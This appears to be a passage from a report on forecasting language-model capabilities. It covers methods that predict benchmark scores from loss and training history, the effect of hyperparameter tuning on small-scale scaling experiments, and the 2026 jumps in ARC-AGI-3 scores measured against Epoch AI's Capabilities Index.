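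The program's rankings of 18 reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true order on tests it hadn't seen, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss on web text. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss perform equally well, because their models shared the same training text and these 18 came from six different families. The best single statistic had a correlation of only 0.54, so the method needs known scores on related tests to learn a good combination of statistics. In a separate experiment, using the new measurements roughly halved the error of forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute within training runs.

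Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast a model's accuracy over the rest of a training run from the first 20%. The network's inputs were the accuracy so far and the model's probabilities on 256,000 separate words. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped curve fitted to average loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the network's error was 1.4 points. A version without any loss information had an error of 1.6 points, so most of the gain there came from the history of accuracy.

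The network also predicts a range for each result, and its 80% ranges contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. Krajewski and colleagues list the lack of such tested ranges as a limitation of their own method. But Hu and colleagues forecast later stages of runs that had already begun, which is easier than forecasting a larger model whose training hasn't started.

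Better measurements don't help if the small models are badly trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

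Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries all miss this range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% for the larger one. Poor tuning raises the loss of small models most, which makes the curve look steeper than it is and the forecast too optimistic. Even with careful tuning, small errors grow during extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues recommend using small experiments mainly to understand how a design behaves as it grows.

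### ARC-AGI-3 and the frontier models of 2026

The fastest recent jump at the frontier was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the benchmark was released, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports 30.16% for that model. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

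Over the same period, the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, rose at close to its usual pace. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis found that the best score on the index had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150, and its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, so the overall trend changed little when the ARC-AGI-3 score jumped. One benchmark is a small part of a broad index, just as addition is a small part of a language model's total loss.

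The three ARC-AGI-3 scores rise suddenly, but they don't form a scaling curve, which shows what happens when one resource grows and everything else stays the same. The models came from two companies and could differ in training text, architecture and training after pretraining, as well as in size. The series also includes only record scores, so it leaves out every model that did worse. The harness alone can change the result substantially. On the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the ARC Prize Foundation measured 99.9% for the same model with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context.

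Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured how much scores can change without more pretraining compute. Using thousands of open models, they estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute, and checked whether this limit held for models released later. It held on four of six benchmarks, but on hard mathematics problems later models kept exceeding it at the same compute. Before further training, pretrained models were close to the limit on a test of knowledge but far below it on mathematics, so further training matters much more for some abilities than for others. A new training method could raise the limit again, and a curve fitted to earlier models would not predict that.

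In March 2026, a forecaster could have extended Epoch's index with some confidence, but could not have used it to predict when scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise. Those scores were below 1%, too low to fit a trend to directly. A useful forecast would have needed a graded measure, such as how far models got in each environment before failing, from a series of models trained in the same way. The forecast would have applied only to larger models from that series on the same harness.
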